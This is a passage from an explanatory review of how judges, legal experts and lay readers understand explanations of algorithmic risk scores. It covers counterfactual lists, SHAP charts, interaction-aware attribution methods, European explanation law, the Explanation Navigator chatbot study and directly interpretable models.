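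One of the researchers' own examples fits this account poorly. In an employment discrimination case, a court may ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of a different race. The court imagines changing a fixed characteristic of one person to test how someone else makes decisions, which is nearly what a counterfactual explanation does. Judges may therefore already be used to reasoning this way but need a display that prompts them to do it, perhaps with a question about what the tool would have recommended for the same man at 23.

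The study's design may also have contributed to the judges' confusion. Asking judges whether they want to revise a decision suggests that something about the case has changed, and the lists described the hypothetical changes in the same terms as the defendant's file. Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that their display could have caused the confusion. They also had no comparison group without legal training. Lay people misread counterfactuals too, but the credit applicants in the earlier interviews made a different mistake. They treated the listed features as the most important ones.

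The judges' decision to ignore the lists may have been reasonable. They had already decided each case, mainly from the charge and the defendant's history, and a list of hypothetical changes contains no evidence about either. Such a list can only help a judge decide how much weight to give the tool's recommendation, so it is of little use to a judge who already gives the recommendation little weight.

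### The judge who saw a use

One judge said a counterfactual might matter if a single change moved the recommendation a long way, for example from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring. The judge would then wonder why the tool was so sensitive and ask someone to explain it, as the researchers had hoped. But the judge also said that such a jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. That does not follow, because the jump depends on something that is not true of the defendant. The original recommendation could still be right, or even too strict.

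The judge could also imagine using counterfactuals to decide what to ask in court. Suppose the recommendation would be lower without a missed court date from more than two years ago, and the defendant has since been through treatment and turned their life around. Knowing how much the missed date affected the recommendation, the judge might take it less seriously. The judge thought this would work in a hearing, where lawyers can supply more background, but not in a decision made on paper.

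### How the judges used the scores

The judges said that when they read the assessment, they looked first at the class of charge and the violence flag, then scanned the risk factors for anything unusual. One never looked at the scores when making decisions in court and considered the tool invalid for domestic violence cases. Another asked how a man with only one charge could score 2 for new criminal activity. This judge had apparently mistaken the score, a forecast of future arrest, for a measure of the current charges.

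Other judges gave the tool more weight. One accepted its recommendations for extreme scores and checked the individual risk factors for scores between 3 and 5. Another followed the matrix whenever it was close to their own view, for the sake of consistency. A third believed that the trainers had asked judges to follow the recommendations. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, instead remembered the trainers saying that judges kept their discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it.

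Eight interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are. Even in a random sample, the same reaction from all eight judges would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69% among judges, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited judges directly and through personal contacts. No real defendant's freedom was at stake, and judges who value their independence have a reason to play down a tool's influence. Still, if all eight judges mistook hypothetical changes for facts, that mistake is probably not rare with this display.

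### Age in COMPAS scores

A judge who has no use for hypothetical changes might still benefit from knowing what drove a score, such as the defendant's age. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) found that age alone can explain almost 60% of the variation in the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, substantially more than criminal history, gender or race.

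Stevenson and Slobogin's abstract attributes "roughly 60% of the risk score" to age, but the result is about variation in scores between defendants. It does not mean that age supplies 60% of any one person's score. A defendant of average age with a long record could score far above the average defendant, with almost none of the difference due to age. The 60% may also include part of the effect of related features, such as age at first arrest.

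Youth can count both for and against a defendant at sentencing. Young people are more likely to reoffend, which may seem to justify a longer sentence if the aim is to prevent crime. They are also less blameworthy, and the US Supreme Court relied on this when it ruled out the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for juvenile offenders. Courts differ in practice. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, of which 40% found that older offenders received longer sentences and 57% found that they received shorter ones.

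Judges can weigh these two effects of youth only if they know how much youth contributed to the score. Stevenson and Slobogin write that a judge may hear that youth is a risk factor without learning how much weight it has. Judges do not find out which features contributed most to a particular defendant's score unless they ask.

The label "high risk" adds to the problem by also suggesting bad character. That judgment may be fair for someone with a record of repeated violence, but not for someone who got the label mainly for being 19. Stevenson and Slobogin compare this with a Florida murder case. The trial court accepted that the defendant's mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so gruesome. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because the gruesomeness was a result of the illness. A judge who makes allowance for a defendant's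 youth, then treats a high score as a sign of bad character, could unknowingly make the same mistake.

This is one of the best arguments for single-feature summaries in court. A judge who read "The score is high mainly because the defendant is 19" would learn something important that the label does not show. The summary would also be a fairly safe simplification if COMPAS is roughly additive, as seems likely. However, Stevenson and Slobogin's evidence is about the score and does not show how judges would react to such an explanation.

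Even when the formula is published, a risk score alone doesn't show which factors produced it. In the Public Safety Assessment's point table, being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the total for a new arrest, the same as three or more violent convictions. A judge who sees a score of 5 out of 6 can't tell which of these it reflects without checking the individual factors.

### SHAP charts in judicial training

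FAIR-PReSONS, a project funded by the European Commission, has built a risk assessment instrument that explains its output with SHAP charts. *System User Manual* (Siafakas and Kotis, 2026) describes it for training courses for judges and other justice professionals in Greece, Bulgaria and Portugal. Each country has its own model, trained on that country's prison records. Users enter the features of a case and receive a probability, a label of low, medium or high risk, and a SHAP chart with a population baseline.

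Siafakas and Kotis explain the role of age well. They tell judges that young people get higher estimates because people their age returned to prison more often in the past, and that this is not a moral judgement. They add that youth can also mean less blame and better prospects of rehabilitation, so judges who follow the manual would know about the conflict that concerns Stevenson and Slobogin.

Siafakas and Kotis rightly state that a link between unemployment or low education and a return to prison does not imply causation, but their worked examples contradict this advice. In one Greek example, a woman's 502 days in prison lowered her estimate, and they take this to indicate that longer exposure to prison has a stabilising effect. They describe a stabilising effect again in another example, where a man's 139 days in prison lowered his estimate.

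The attributions do not support this reading, because a negative sign does not show that more days would lower the estimate further. If most prisoners serve longer than 139 days, the man's attribution could even mean that short stays are associated with lower risk. Even if longer stays were associated with lower risk, prison might not be the cause. Lay people make the same mistake about signs, but it is more serious in a manual for judges, because a judge who believed that more time in prison lowered people's risk would have a reason to impose longer sentences.

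The manual does not explain how SHAP divides a joint effect between features. Siafakas and Kotis describe one prediction as a "balanced interaction" of different variables, but they mean only that some features raised the estimate and others lowered it, which also happens in an additive model. Real interactions are plausible in these data, since the man who had served 139 days had a ten-year sentence, and the same 139 days would mean something different for someone with a five-month sentence. If the model captures this interaction, a standard SHAP chart spreads the joint effect over two bars.

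The probabilities and labels are also easy to misread:

| Example | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Greece 1 | 68% | Medium |
| Greece 2 | 73% | Medium |
| Bulgaria 1 | 63% | High |
| Bulgaria 2 | 17% | Low |
| Portugal 1 | 19% | Low |
| Portugal 2 | 70% | High |

A probability of 73% counts as medium risk in Greece, while 63% counts as high risk in Bulgaria. The two models also predict different outcomes. Bulgarian records do not show when the same person returns to prison, so the developers instead trained the Bulgarian model to predict whether someone enters prison or probation.

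In the second Portuguese example, the man's probability of returning to prison within three years is 24%. Siafakas and Kotis conclude that his short-term risk is much higher than his long-term risk. But if the 70% is his overall probability of returning, as another part of the manual describes it, most of that risk must come after the third year.

In the first Bulgarian example, a woman is recorded as entering prison at 33 and leaving at 32. The written explanation covers her completed sentence and her education but not the impossible ages. An attribution describes how a model used the data it received, so it can look normal even when the data are wrong.

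Siafakas and Kotis report no test of whether judges read the charts correctly. In the training exercise, participants agree on the inputs for a case, run the model and discuss the results. The manual warns judges against relying too heavily on the output, but not against misreading the sign of a bar.

### Legal experts and SHAP

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European data protection law to assess explanations of a refused loan. They approached about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Participants took the role of the bank's in-house legal adviser. Each saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactual examples, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for the opposite result.

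| Explanation | Experts | Gives enough information about the reasons | Lets the customer contest the decision | Lets the customer check that it was lawful and fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one decision | 8 | No, narrowly | Evenly split | No |
| Counterfactual examples | 6 | No agreement | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Rules | 4 | No | No or unsure | No agreement |

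Some of the experts themselves found SHAP charts hard to read. One called the chart for a single decision too difficult, and two thought it could mislead people. Another pointed out that customers would at least know where to ask more questions. One expert suspected that the whole-model chart gave the misleading impression that customers could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a current account.

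In the interviews, some experts wanted a justification as well as a description of how the model had worked. A customer may want to argue that the bank should not have used a feature at all, or that it means something different in their case. Knowing how much the feature added to the risk score helps little with either argument. State and colleagues also showed each expert two refusals, one of a customer who really was high risk and one of a customer the model had wrongly classified as high risk. Whether the classification was correct made little difference to the experts' assessments.

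The study measured the experts' opinions, and none of its questions tested whether they had understood the charts. Only four to eight experts assessed each explanation of a single decision, so the narrow majorities mean very little. The clearest result is that most experts doubted that either kind of SHAP chart would help a customer check whether a decision was lawful and fair. State and colleagues did not conclude that any of the methods complied with the law.

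### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the Austrian phone contract case, the credit agency told the customer only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian court found this insufficient. An expert appointed by another court thought the customer should get the data, the formula, the value of each factor in her case, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the calculation.

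The Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it used, so that people can understand which of their data went into the decision, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The court did not require the agency to disclose everything. If a company claims that the description would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must balance the interests of both sides. The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release.

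Defendants can make little use of this right. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) note in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that it applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, whereas most AI in courts assists a human judge. However, in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If the same reasoning applied to courts, defendants would have a stronger claim to an explanation where judges usually followed the score than where they often overrode it.

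The EU's AI Act fits courts better because its Article 86 also covers AI that assists judges, as Metikoš and van Domselaar explain. The article entitles the person affected to a meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the Act's duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement may also delay the practical effect of Article 86.

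A single-feature summary would probably not satisfy the Court's test by itself. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and she must know enough to challenge the result. "The main reason was your address" identifies only one piece of data. If the address is wrong, she cannot tell from the summary whether correcting it would change the decision, although the company could find out by running the model on the corrected record.

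Under Article 86, a single feature could count as one of the main elements of a decision, especially if it was necessary and sufficient for the label. But the explanation would also have to describe how the score affected the judge's decision, and no attribution contains that information.

### Effects of scores on judges' decisions

Misread explanations do less damage if scores have little influence on judges. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment instruments have so far had modest effects at most. They describe the first randomised field trial, in which judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment in some of 1,891 cases. The judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but receiving them made no significant difference to the judges' error rates. Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them, so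 the 70% figure does not measure influence.

A meta-analysis of 22 non-randomised studies by Viljoen and colleagues found lower incarceration rates where courts used the instruments, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of all defendants would otherwise be locked up, that ratio would lower the share to 39%, which is a large change, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to doubt the effect than its size.

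Judges also override the tools often, with mixed results. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. So an override can mean that a judge has noticed something important that the score leaves out, or has reacted to an irrelevant fact.

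Other studies suggest that judges rely on fewer facts than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple rule based on two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants if the charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk if it was serious. The eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study also looked first at the charge. These findings make it harder to take judges' own accounts of their reasoning at face value. They also mean that a one-feature explanation would often compete with a judgement that already depends on one or two facts.

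An explanation could still make a score harder to reject. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a summary of a theoretical paper about COMPAS, argues that judges who follow a high score can defend themselves by pointing to the science, whereas those who depart from it must justify their decision. A simple reason such as "prior arrests" would then give a judge a convenient way to defend agreeing with the score. This is plausible, but the argument isn't based on a test with judges, and frequent overrides count against a strong version of it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges substitute scores for their own thinking. Stevenson and Doleac found in a study of sentencing that the influence of the algorithm's recommendations declined over time. But these studies measured the effect of scores and recommendations, so they don't show whether adding a reason would make judges more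 likely to follow them.

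## What helps readers notice what an explanation leaves out?

Under the joint rule from earlier, a young defendant who has missed a court date scores 60, and a SHAP chart gives 25 points to each of the two features. The chart doesn't show that either feature alone would add only 5 points. Designers could show the joint effect, tell readers what they can't learn from the chart, or replace the model with one that people can read directly. How well each remedy works depends on what readers understand afterwards, which few researchers have tested. The arguments for and against an output, discussed earlier, address whether the output is right, which is a different problem.

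### Shapley rules for pairs of features

For single features, four rules leave only one possible set of attributions. The attributions must add up to the difference from the baseline and meet the additivity condition discussed earlier. Features that affect the model in the same way must get the same amount, and a feature that the model ignores must get nothing. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *FAITH-SHAP* that these rules no longer leave only one possible set once groups of features get their own attributions.

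The joint rule shows why. After each feature gets its separate 5 points, 40 points remain. Suppose each feature gets $s$ of them and the pair gets $p$. The four rules require only that

$$2s+p=40$$

The pair's share, $p$, could be anything from 0 to 40 points. If $p$ is 0, each feature's share, $s$, is 20, and the result is the ordinary Shapley values. An explanation without pairs has no $p$, so $s$ has to be 20.

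An older method, the Shapley interaction index, gives 25 points to each feature and 40 to the pair. These add up to 90, but there are only 50 points to explain, so a reader who summed them would count the joint effect twice.

Faith-Shap, the method of Tsai and colleagues, chooses the numbers that best reproduce the model's output. For any group of features, the numbers for its members and subgroups should add up to roughly what the model would output if only that group were present:

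$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le \ell}e_T\Bigr]^2$$

As in the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present. The number for group $T$ is $e_T$, and the empty group's number is the baseline output. The designer sets $\ell$, the size of the largest group that gets a number, and $\mu(S)$ is the weight on fitting group $S$ well. Different weights give different methods, and Tsai and colleagues prove that only one of these methods obeys all four rules. With $\ell=1$, that method gives ordinary Shapley values.

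For the joint rule, Faith-Shap gives 5, 5 and 40, which reproduces all four possible scores. An exact fit may be impossible when more features interact than the explanation allows. Suppose another rule starts at 10 points and adds 60 only if the defendant is young, has missed a court date and has a pending charge. An explanation limited to pairs has no natural place for this three-way effect, and the methods put it in different places:

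| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total (should be 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 20 | 30 | 150 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −10 | 30 | 60 |

The Shapley–Taylor index satisfies the same four rules plus a fifth, which moves large joint effects into the largest groups allowed. Faith-Shap fits the model better. Its squared errors total 600 over the six cases in which only one or two of the features are present, compared with 1,200 for Shapley–Taylor. But it gives youth −10 points, although youth never lowers a score under this scoring rule. A reader could easily take the better-fitting numbers to mean that being young lowers a defendant's score.

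The methods can even give the same interaction opposite signs. In an example by Tsai and colleagues, a team drawn from 11 people earns 1 unit per person minus 0.1 for every pair, except that a team of fewer than two earns nothing. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the −0.1 in the formula, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair a positive number. Anyone charting interactions therefore needs to name the method as well as the baseline.

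Allowing larger groups of features reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. Enouen and Liu extended their theorem about Shapley values to Faith-Shap, showing that an explanation with groups of up to $k$ features is enough only for models with no interaction among more than $k$ features.

### A word for how each feature acts

Another option is to describe the interaction in a word. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a feature's effect when all the other features have baseline values with its effect when they have their actual values. For youth, with an older defendant who has never missed a date as the baseline, this separates the three rules that gave identical Shapley values:

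| Rule | Effect of youth without the missed date | Effect of youth with the missed date | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 25 | 25 | Standalone |
| Joint | 5 | 45 | Amplified |
| Redundant | 50 | 0 | Redundant |

Three more labels are "inactive," for a feature with no relevant effect; "gated," for one whose effect the other features weaken or switch off without replacing it; and "reversed," for one whose effect the other features turn in the opposite direction. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, smoking had a large effect of its own and an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

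Interaction values alone cannot always distinguish a redundant feature, where another feature has the same effect, from a gated one, where a necessary condition is missing. Both can have the same negative interaction value. In Oh's tests on eight real data sets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. These tests measured how well the labels describe models, not whether people understand a word such as "gated". The label "amplified" by itself also does not identify the other feature responsible.

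### How people cope with interaction displays

People seem to like explanations that include interactions. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) asked 60 online workers to compare pairs of explanations for a model that classified film reviews. One explanation in each pair scored single words, and the other replaced some of those words with a group, such as "absolutely, no". Five workers judged the pair for each of 40 sentences, and the majority preferred the explanation with the group for 65% of the sentences. However, preference is weak evidence of understanding, as the helpfulness ratings in the exam study showed.

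A more direct test used FINCH, a program that shows how features interact by adding them one at a time. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) demonstrates the program on bicycle rentals. The program first draws a curve of predicted rentals by hour, which peaks in the rush hours. When the user adds "weekend", it draws a second curve from weekend records only, and the rush-hour peaks disappear. Adding "winter" produces a third curve. An optional view separates the new feature's own effect from its interaction with the earlier ones. A dotted line marks where the curve would be if winter lowered rentals equally at every hour, and the gap between that line and the actual curve is the interaction.

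Five people with extensive experience in machine learning tried FINCH. Some needed help with the step-by-step curves, but all learned to read them. All five struggled with the view that separated out the interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it. They still gave the program an excellent usability score of 82 out of 100. Kleinau and colleagues think this view may need major changes or a longer tutorial. Correlated features can also produce a misleading gap in the view even when the model is additive, because FINCH averages predictions over real records.

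Another small study suggests that experts who can identify the important features may still not see how those features work together. Two visualisation experts and a meteorologist used a tool called XALIGN to examine a model that classified differences between weather forecasts and observations of ice in clouds (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, *XALIGN*, 2026). The tool shows attributions from LIME and two versions of SHAP side by side for the same random forest, and marks how often each range of a feature's values appears in the forest's decision rules.

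All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. All three said it was harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction, which Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute to interactions. The display may add to this difficulty. A decision rule combines several conditions, but XALIGN counts them feature by feature, so the user can't see which ones occurred together.

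The experts suggested adding a plain-language summary. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier comparison in which people understood a SHAP or LIME chart better when it came with a ChatGPT summary, though the paper treats understanding largely as the user's own perception. A summary written only from a SHAP chart also can't recover a joint effect that SHAP has split between two bars.

Lay readers have trouble with interactions too. In the *EUCA* user study, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heat map of two features, such as age and body weight. Most answers about a similar map in the disease-risk survey were correct, but that survey asked about one specific change, which a reader can check by finding two points on the map. Describing an interaction is probably harder, because the reader has to compare how the colours change across several rows. Participants in the *EUCA*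 study wanted to choose which pairs of features to see, and one wanted the software to point out the important combinations.

### Correcting a misreading when it happens

The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that corrects misreadings in response to a user's questions. Xuan and colleagues designed it after their nine interviews, in which neither a dashboard of three displays nor an ordinary chatbot reliably corrected earlier mistakes. The ordinary chatbot answered each question with a suitable explanation but never told people that they had misread the first one. The Navigator adds that step:

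1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks a prepared description of the current display to see whether the display can answer the question.
3. If not, it states what the display cannot show and why.
4. It then supplies another explanation that can answer the question.

Suppose a user sees one curve per feature and asks which feature mattered most. The Navigator replies that each curve shows how the score would change if that feature changed and the others stayed the same, not how much the feature contributed to the current score. It then shows a SHAP chart. The design follows research on correcting misconceptions, which suggests that people revise a false belief more readily when a text identifies the belief, explains why it is wrong and offers a replacement.

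Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Participants saw either SHAP charts or curves for credit applicants. One third got the display with a short note about what it showed. Another third could also question a chatbot that only stated the display's limits (steps 1 to 3). The rest used the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

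Everyone then worked without a chatbot to answer ten questions about two new applicants. The display gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
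| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The Navigator's advantage over the note was 37.0 percentage points for SHAP charts and 44.2 for curves. About half of these gains came from stating the limits, and the rest came from supplying a second explanation. Each step made a statistically significant difference.

With SHAP charts, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 80.4% with the Navigator. This suggests that the chatbot's repeated talk of limits did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their accuracy on those questions. The paper's overall accuracy figures do not quite match these results. It reports 49.3% for the SHAP chart with a note, while the two kinds of question together imply 44.3%, but this discrepancy is small compared with the effect.

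People who had only the short note, which described what the display showed, missed more than 70% of the unanswerable questions. A standard line under a chart in a refusal letter or court report may therefore do little unless it addresses the particular mistake the reader is about to make. The timing of the correction may matter too, since the judges who received extra training on counterfactuals got it before they started on the cases and still misread the lists.

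Stating limits without offering an alternative also had a drawback. People given only the limits rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people given just the note did. The full Navigator removed that effect, and people found it more useful than the chatbot that only stated limits.

The result has several limits. Even with the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They took the test immediately after using it, so the effect may fade. Participants with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the benefit may come from the extra practice. The Navigator's prepared descriptions covered the mistakes from the interviews, and the test asked about many of them. The online test didn't include a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that these work less well comes from only nine people.

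The test also provides little evidence about interactions. Some questions were about whether raising a feature would raise other applicants' scores too, which depends partly on interactions, but the averages combine these questions with other types. Participants made no decisions about applicants, so the study does not show whether better reading leads to better decisions.

### Models that people can read directly

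Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who reconstructed COMPAS, went further in 2019, arguing that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can understand directly, instead of on black boxes with explanations attached. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the main families of such models as a nested series. Point scores such as the Public Safety Assessment are a simple kind of linear model, linear models are a kind of additive model, and generalized additive models extend the series. A generalized additive model has one curve per feature, adds the heights of the curves and may convert the total into a probability.

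With an additive point score, a reader can see each feature's effect on the total, and there are no joint effects to divide among features. But some tasks need interactions between features, as in the examples of the bird photographs and the joint rule.

A compromise is to add a few terms that each depend on two features:

$$g(\text{expected output})=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

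Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features, and $g$ is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to log-odds. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), Lou and colleagues introduced a model of this kind in 2013, and Caruana and colleagues applied it to pneumonia in 2015, matching the accuracy of the best models of the time. Caruana and colleagues argued that pairwise terms remain understandable because a heat map can display them, as *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports. One pairwise term is enough to represent the joint rule, and its heat map would have four cells.

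Enouen and Liu conclude from earlier work that additive models, or models with pairwise terms, are often accurate enough for tabular data. They recommend that anyone who wants to use SHAP on a complex model also train an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is just as accurate, or can closely reproduce the complex model's predictions, SHAP explanations of the complex model are generally trustworthy. Reproducing the predictions is the better check because it tests the complex model itself, not only the task. If the additive model passes, the developer could also use it in place of the complex one.

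A readable model can still be long. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) prints all 45 curves and surfaces that its model uses to make a prediction about one hospital patient. It acknowledges that they may take some time to understand, but notes that an arbitrary function of 30 features would be harder to draw. A doctor with only a few minutes would still want a summary, and someone would have to choose what to leave out of it, but anyone could check the summary against the full model.

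The reader tests described earlier give this remedy mixed support. People read the short rules of Lumadjeng and colleagues well, but they had much more trouble with the tree and the equation in the disease-risk survey. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the weights sometimes made it harder for people to correct an obvious mistake. Readable models make accurate summaries possible and let experts check them, but lay readers may still need help.

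### A checklist for attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions:

- Three items define the question. A study should report the model and the exact output it explains, what counts as a feature and how the chart displays it, and the baseline.
- Four describe the method. They cover how the software fills in absent features, how it samples groups of features or the path from the baseline, which mathematical rules the attributions obey, and how precise any approximation is.
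- Three concern the evidence. The researcher should check that the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are scrambled, measure how faithful and stable they are, and list the known problems that could apply.

The checklist would prevent some of the confusion described earlier, because every study would have to state its baseline. But none of its ten items requires a study to report interactions or test whether readers understand the chart. Sarpong and Commey's list of eight common failures also omits interactions. A study of the joint rule could report everything on the checklist and still publish a chart with 25 points for each feature.

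The researcher could expose the problem under the item on faithfulness by comparing the chart with a run of the model without the missed date. That result would help a researcher who reads the technical report, but a defendant who sees only the chart would not learn of it.

### The 60-point score in one sentence

These remedies suggest how to summarise the joint rule for someone who has time for only one sentence:

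> The score is 60 because the defendant is young and has missed a court date. With either one alone it would be 15, and with neither it would be 10.

The sentence names both features, gives the baseline, and contains all the information in the rule. If the missed date turns out to be a clerical error, the reader can see that the correct score is 15. The reader can also see that an older defendant with a missed date would score 15. The sentence doesn't give either feature its own number, which readers could mistake for the effect of changing that feature.

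Faith-Shap's version, "5 points for youth, 5 for the missed date and 40 for having both", contains the same information but is easier to misread. Someone might think that correcting the missed date would remove 5 points, or 40, when it would remove 45. Readers given complete scores don't have to do this arithmetic. Complete scores also distinguish the three rules with identical attributions, since each rule gives a different score to someone with only one feature.

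For a larger model, software could produce the sentence by running the model four times, changing only the two named features. The sentence should then add "with everything else in the file unchanged", because other features might interact with these two. Three interacting features would need eight scores, which is too many for one sentence. A safer summary would then name all three and give the new score for the one change the reader is most likely to ask about.

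The sentence is based on the arithmetic and has not been tested with readers. In the disease-risk survey, people did much worse with a sentence describing two joint changes than with the map. A table of the four scores might therefore work better than the sentence where space allows.
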